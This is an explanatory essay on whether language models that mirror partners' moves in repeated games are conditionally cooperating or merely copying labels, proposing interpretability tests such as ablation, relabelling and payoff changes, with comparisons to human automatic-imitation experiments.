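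Copying can also be a good way to play. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, place tit-for-tat in a class of simple imitation rules that even very sophisticated players essentially can't beat in many repeated games, including every symmetric two-player, two-action game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner can get 5 points ahead by defecting while tit-for-tat cooperates. To do this again, the partner must first cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, which erases the lead. Tit-for-tat therefore never falls more than 5 points behind, however long the match lasts, and it does this without using the payoffs to choose its moves.

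Another rule in this class, imitate-if-better, copies the partner only when the partner earned more in the last round:

| Last round | Tit-for-tat | Imitate-if-better |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Player cooperated, partner defected | Defect | Defect |
| Player defected, partner cooperated | Cooperate | Defect |
| Both defected | Defect | Defect |

In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, GPT-4o cooperated only after mutual cooperation, which fits the right-hand column. A player that follows this rule responds to payoffs but never cooperates again once it has defected. Responding to payoffs is therefore not enough for conditional cooperation, because the player also has to return cooperation when that pays.

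### What a system computes and how it computes it

The objection draws on three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 for analysing any system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to language models.

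One of Marr's examples was a cash register, which computes sums because addition has the properties we expect of a bill. For instance, the total doesn't depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items. The machine might add decimal digits from right to left and carry, or it might use binary numbers. Either method can run on gears or transistors.

Mirroring has a description at each level too:

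| Level | Possible description of mirroring | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Returns cooperation because doing so pays | Change the payoffs |
| Algorithmic | Finds the partner's last move and plays the same one | Change the labels or the layout |
| Implementation | A head attends to the partner's label and raises its logit | Ablate or patch the head |

*From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) gave an earlier version of the idea, with four levels it called "nearly independent". The problem largely determines what a system computes, while the available hardware determines which mechanisms it can use. Ku and colleagues list induction heads at the implementation level. Conditional cooperation belongs at the computational level, because it includes a reason for the move. Since they describe different levels, "the model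 copies" and "the model cooperates conditionally" can both be true.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes what it calls the Redescription Fallacy, the mistake of arguing that a system can't model a mental capacity because its workings can be described in simpler, less abstract terms. By that reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it only has hammers that strike strings.

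Finding a copying head isn't enough reason to dismiss the idea that a model is cooperating. It also isn't evidence that the model cooperates conditionally, because the same head could repeat an item from a shopping list. To find out what the head contributes to, a researcher has to change the problem and see whether the copying changes too.

### What should control the copying

Matching the partner's move is right only in some games. If a copying head serves conditional cooperation, the model should therefore copy more or less depending on the payoffs, who made the move and what the move's label means.

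Payoffs matter because matching a defection can protect a player in one game and lower its score in another. The source of the move matters because a defection by the partner is a reason to defect, while the same label from a stranger in another match usually isn't. To test whether a model responds to a move's meaning or just its letter, a researcher can cross the labels so that J means cooperate for the model but defect for the partner, and F means the reverse. When the partner cooperates by playing F, a conditional cooperator answers with J, whereas a head that copies the letter promotes F, the model's label for defecting.

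Experiments on other tasks show that models can have controls of this kind. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) studies questions where the prompt and the model's training give different answers. The researchers found a small part of the internal activity that can be adjusted to make the model favor one source or the other. Adjusting it was more effective when the model could copy the answer directly from the prompt.

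*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) steered three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters between copying an answer from the prompt and recalling one from training. At the best layer, steering away from copying recovered the stored answer for 52–70% of the questions in one set. This took a steering strength of 30, but inducing copying took only 3. If the same holds in games, a model may need a strong signal from the payoffs to stop copying.

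In both studies, researchers supplied the control by fine-tuning or steering. The copy suppression head that McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small works without either and makes the model's probabilities more accurate overall, but it responds to the token the model is about to predict, not to how copying would affect the payoff. None of these results shows that a payoff table can reduce copying.

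Some models' cooperation depends on both the partner and the payoffs. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave models a score for how similar their partner was to them in a prisoner's dilemma. When cooperation brought larger benefits, the Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma models almost always cooperated once the score reached 10% to 30%, a lower threshold than with the original payoffs. The GPT model's behaviour didn't change. Multiplying all payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference, although Han and colleagues found that such rescaling could shift cooperation a lot. The study measured cooperation rather than mirroring, so we can't tell whether the same information would control a copying head.

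Payoffs can also influence a model's choice more than its partner's past moves do. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, the model started defecting once it concluded in its reasoning that the partner always cooperates, whereas mirroring would have led it to cooperate.

Requiring that the payoffs control the behaviour may seem too strict. A person who returns favours out of habit might keep doing so in an unusual game where it doesn't benefit them, and most of us would still call that reciprocity. A model could have learned a similar habit because tit-for-tat scores well in many games. The payoffs would then explain why training produced the habit, but they wouldn't control it in a particular match. Whether to call this cooperation is partly a question of definition, but a habit differs in practice from behaviour controlled by the payoffs because it persists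 when they change.

A model can also fail the payoff test because of how the researcher words the question. Ku and colleagues distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the behaviour in a particular test. If a model keeps matching in a game where it shouldn't, the researcher should try other descriptions of the payoffs before concluding that they have no influence.

### Two models with the same copying head

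In this invented example, two models each have one head that finds the partner's last label and adds 2.0 to the log-odds of playing it. Without the head, both models cooperate half the time. With it, they cooperate 88% of the time after the partner cooperates and 12% after the partner defects. Their mirroring score is the difference between these rates, 76.

The head's contribution is always 2.0 in the ungated model, but in the gated model, other components reduce it to 0.2 when copying would be inappropriate.

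| Situation | Gated model's score | Ungated model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with more rounds to come | 76 | 76 |
| The same game with the head removed | 0 | 0 |
| Last round of chicken | 10 | 76 |
| The recorded move is a stranger's | 10 | 76 |
| Crossed labels | −10 | −76 |

In the fourth row, the score compares the model's cooperation after the stranger cooperated and after the stranger defected.

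The first two rows are identical, so neither the mirroring score nor the ablation distinguishes the models. They differ when matching the partner's move earns fewer points than doing the opposite. In the version of chicken described earlier, cooperating with a defector earns 1 point and mutual defection earns 0. If the partner repeats its last move, the best reply in the last round is the opposite move. Averaged over both possible moves by the partner, the ungated model earns 1.7 points, the gated model 2.2 and a player who always chooses the best reply 3.0.

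The gated model is therefore not yet a good player. It stops copying when matching is a bad move, but it has no other component that selects a better one. A full conditional cooperator would also have a high positive score with crossed labels, because it would translate the partner's F into its own J. Control over copying is evidence that copying serves a purpose, but conditional cooperation also requires choosing the right move when copying would give the wrong one.

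A researcher could look for the gate with activation patching. If patching activations from the chicken prompt into the prisoner's dilemma stops the head from copying, something earlier in the network controls the head. That control could be responding to the payoff lost by matching, but it could also be responding to unfamiliar numbers or the words "last round". The researcher should therefore also patch from a prisoner's dilemma that announces its last round and from one with rescaled payoffs.

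### Copying in games between people

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with people, who tend to imitate gestures they see. To test whether this is automatic or deliberate, they have used games in which imitation is a mistake. Players in these games see the gestures during the round, so the experiments are a precedent for the method more than for copying a move from the previous round.

Cook, Bird and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic imitation in a strategic context*, had 45 people play rock-paper-scissors in groups of three, with two playing and one umpiring. In some matches one player wore a blindfold, and in others both did. The players had to gesture at the same time, but small differences in timing sometimes let the sighted player see the other's gesture first. Whoever won more rounds in a set of 60 received £2.50, and neither player was paid for a tied set.

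If the sighted player imitated the blindfolded one, there would be more draws than the one in three expected by chance. In the 14 groups analysed, 36.3% of rounds were draws when one player could see and 33.3% when neither could. The first figure was significantly above chance, but the difference between the two was only borderline significant (one-tailed p = 0.05). In a separate filmed test with four pairs, the blindfolded player was ahead by more than 200 milliseconds in 17.2% of rounds, a lead the researchers considered long enough for automatic imitation.

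Cook and colleagues also checked whether players copied gestures from the previous round, which is closer to mirroring in a language model. Sighted players repeated the other player's last gesture in 27.2% of rounds, less often than the 33.3% expected by chance, although the difference just missed statistical significance.

Aczel, Bago and Foldes repeated the experiment in 2012 with twice as many people and didn't find the extra draws. Belot, Crawford and Heyes (2013), in *Players of Matching Pennies automatically imitate opponents’ gestures against strong incentives*, replied that the players in the replication had moved their fists in time with the umpire's count. This probably made their gestures more simultaneous and left less opportunity to imitate. But Belot and colleagues also criticised the original experiment, because players could expect to gain only about one penny per match by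 avoiding imitation.

In their own experiment, 54 students showed an open or a closed hand. One player won if the gestures matched and the other won if they differed, and each win paid 10 pence. One of the two always wore a blindfold. Sighted players matched in 52.13% of games when matching won and in 50.69% when it lost. Belot and colleagues used both rates to separate deliberate responses from automatic ones:

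match rate when matching wins = 0.5 + s/2 + c/2

match rate when matching loses = 0.5 − s/2 + c/2

Here s is the share of games in which the player deliberately follows the incentives, and c is the share in which the player copies automatically. In the remaining games the player chooses at random. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives s = 1.44%. Adding the two rates and subtracting 1 gives c = 2.82%.

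These estimates are fragile. The 50.69% isn't significantly above chance, and neither effect is significant in a regression on all 4,320 games. When the data are split, automatic copying is significant only in the first ten games of each block of 20, and deliberate responses only in the last ten. Belot and colleagues interpret this as players learning to resist imitation. But if we treat the two estimates as independent, copying falls by only about 1.4 standard errors between the two halves, which chance could easily explain.

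Later evidence counts against automatic imitation in rock-paper-scissors. Aczel, Kekecs and colleagues (2015), in *An empirical analysis of the methodology of automatic imitation research*, filmed the games and found that more than 80% of the data were irrelevant to automatic behaviour. After filtering, they found no automatic imitation, but they did find that earlier gestures affected play, which could bias an analysis that ignores them. Ito (2017), in *Stimulus-Response Compatibility Effect*, repeated the experiment with 42 people in Japan and also found no imitation.

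Outside such games, there is some evidence that human imitation can be automatic and still vary with the social setting. *Group Dynamics in Automatic Imitation* (Gleibs, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) reports that in a reaction-time task with 99 students, the strength of imitation depended on the combination of whether the other person belonged to the student's own group and whether the student expected to cooperate or compete.

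For language models, the formula is more useful than the human results. Suppose a prompt states that the partner will repeat its last move, and a model matches that move 90% of the time when matching wins and 40% when matching loses. Then s is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and c is 0.90 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.30. The value of c could come from label copying or from a fixed mirroring rule. Using new labels in every round would help separate these.

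The formula assumes that each choice has a single source, whereas a transformer sums several contributions to its logits. In log-odds, the two match rates are 2.20 and −0.41. Their average, 0.90, is the push towards matching that doesn't depend on the incentives, and half their difference, 1.30, is the push that does.

Belot and colleagues also consider a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves slightly earlier and the other automatically imitates that move. The first player then effectively chooses between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and does better by cooperating. Similarly, a language model that always copies its partner's last move gives the partner a reason to cooperate as long as more rounds remain, whatever causes the mirroring.

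### Reading the test results together

The table below combines three tests described earlier: removing the copying heads, giving the moves new labels in every round, and changing the payoffs so that matching is a mistake. It applies only if the researcher has also run the controls for each test. "Yes" means the mirroring mostly disappears, or reverses in the payoff test.

| Ablation removes it | Relabelling removes it | Payoffs change it | Conclusion supported | Best remaining alternative |
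|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Label copying that ignores payoffs | A fixed mirroring rule that needs familiar labels |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Label copying under the control of the payoffs | The new game's wording, not its payoffs, stops the copying |
| Yes | No | No | A fixed mirroring rule that uses these heads | The ablation also removed function vector heads that carry the rule |
| Yes | No | Yes | Conditional cooperation that uses these heads to read the record | Separate learned rules for familiar games |
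| No | Yes | No | Label copying through other components | A mirroring rule tied to particular words |
| No | Yes | Yes | A response to payoffs that needs stable labels | Controlled copying through backup heads |
| No | No | No | A fixed mirroring rule that doesn't need these heads | Conditional cooperation, with the new payoffs misunderstood |
| No | No | Yes | Conditional cooperation without these heads | Separate learned rules for familiar games |
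| Partly | Partly | Partly | Copying adds to a response to payoffs | A fixed rule adds to it, and the changes weaken that rule |
| Partly | No | Yes | Conditional cooperation that partly relies on these heads | General damage from the ablation |

In the second row, which is the case the objection describes, label copying produces the mirroring, but the model copies only when matching improves its payoff. Tests with crossed labels and a stranger's moves would then show whether the copying also depends on what the labels mean and who made the move. The first row is the clearest evidence against conditional cooperation, though even there the model might have a mirroring rule that it can't apply to unfamiliar labels.

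The researcher can draw payoffs at random to rule out separate learned rules for familiar games. A model that has memorised how to play the prisoner's dilemma and chicken should do worse in games without a name, while a model that compares payoffs should still match its partner's moves, but only when doing so gives it a higher payoff.

### When copying adds to a real response

Mixed results may be common. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue from research on models' internal workings that language models use several kinds of mechanism in parallel. A model can also use a correct method and still be biased towards likely text. For example, Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a 2023 model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more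 common in ordinary text.

To detect such a mixture in a game, a researcher can vary the labels and the payoffs together. These mirroring scores are invented:

| | Same labels throughout | New labels in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pays | 70 | 45 |
| Matching is costly | −5 | −30 |

Keeping the same labels adds 25 points in both rows, so this part of the mirroring doesn't depend on the payoffs. Penalizing matching lowers the score by 75 points in both columns, so the model also responds to the payoffs even when it has no label to copy. If the payoffs controlled the copying, the labels would make much less difference in the bottom row, with scores of perhaps −28 and −30. The researcher should repeat the comparison in log-odds.

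Ablation can then test whether the copying heads cause the 25-point difference. Removing them should lower the score of 70 to about 45 and leave the score with new labels unchanged. If removing them lowers that score too, the heads do more than copy labels and may help the model identify what its partner did.
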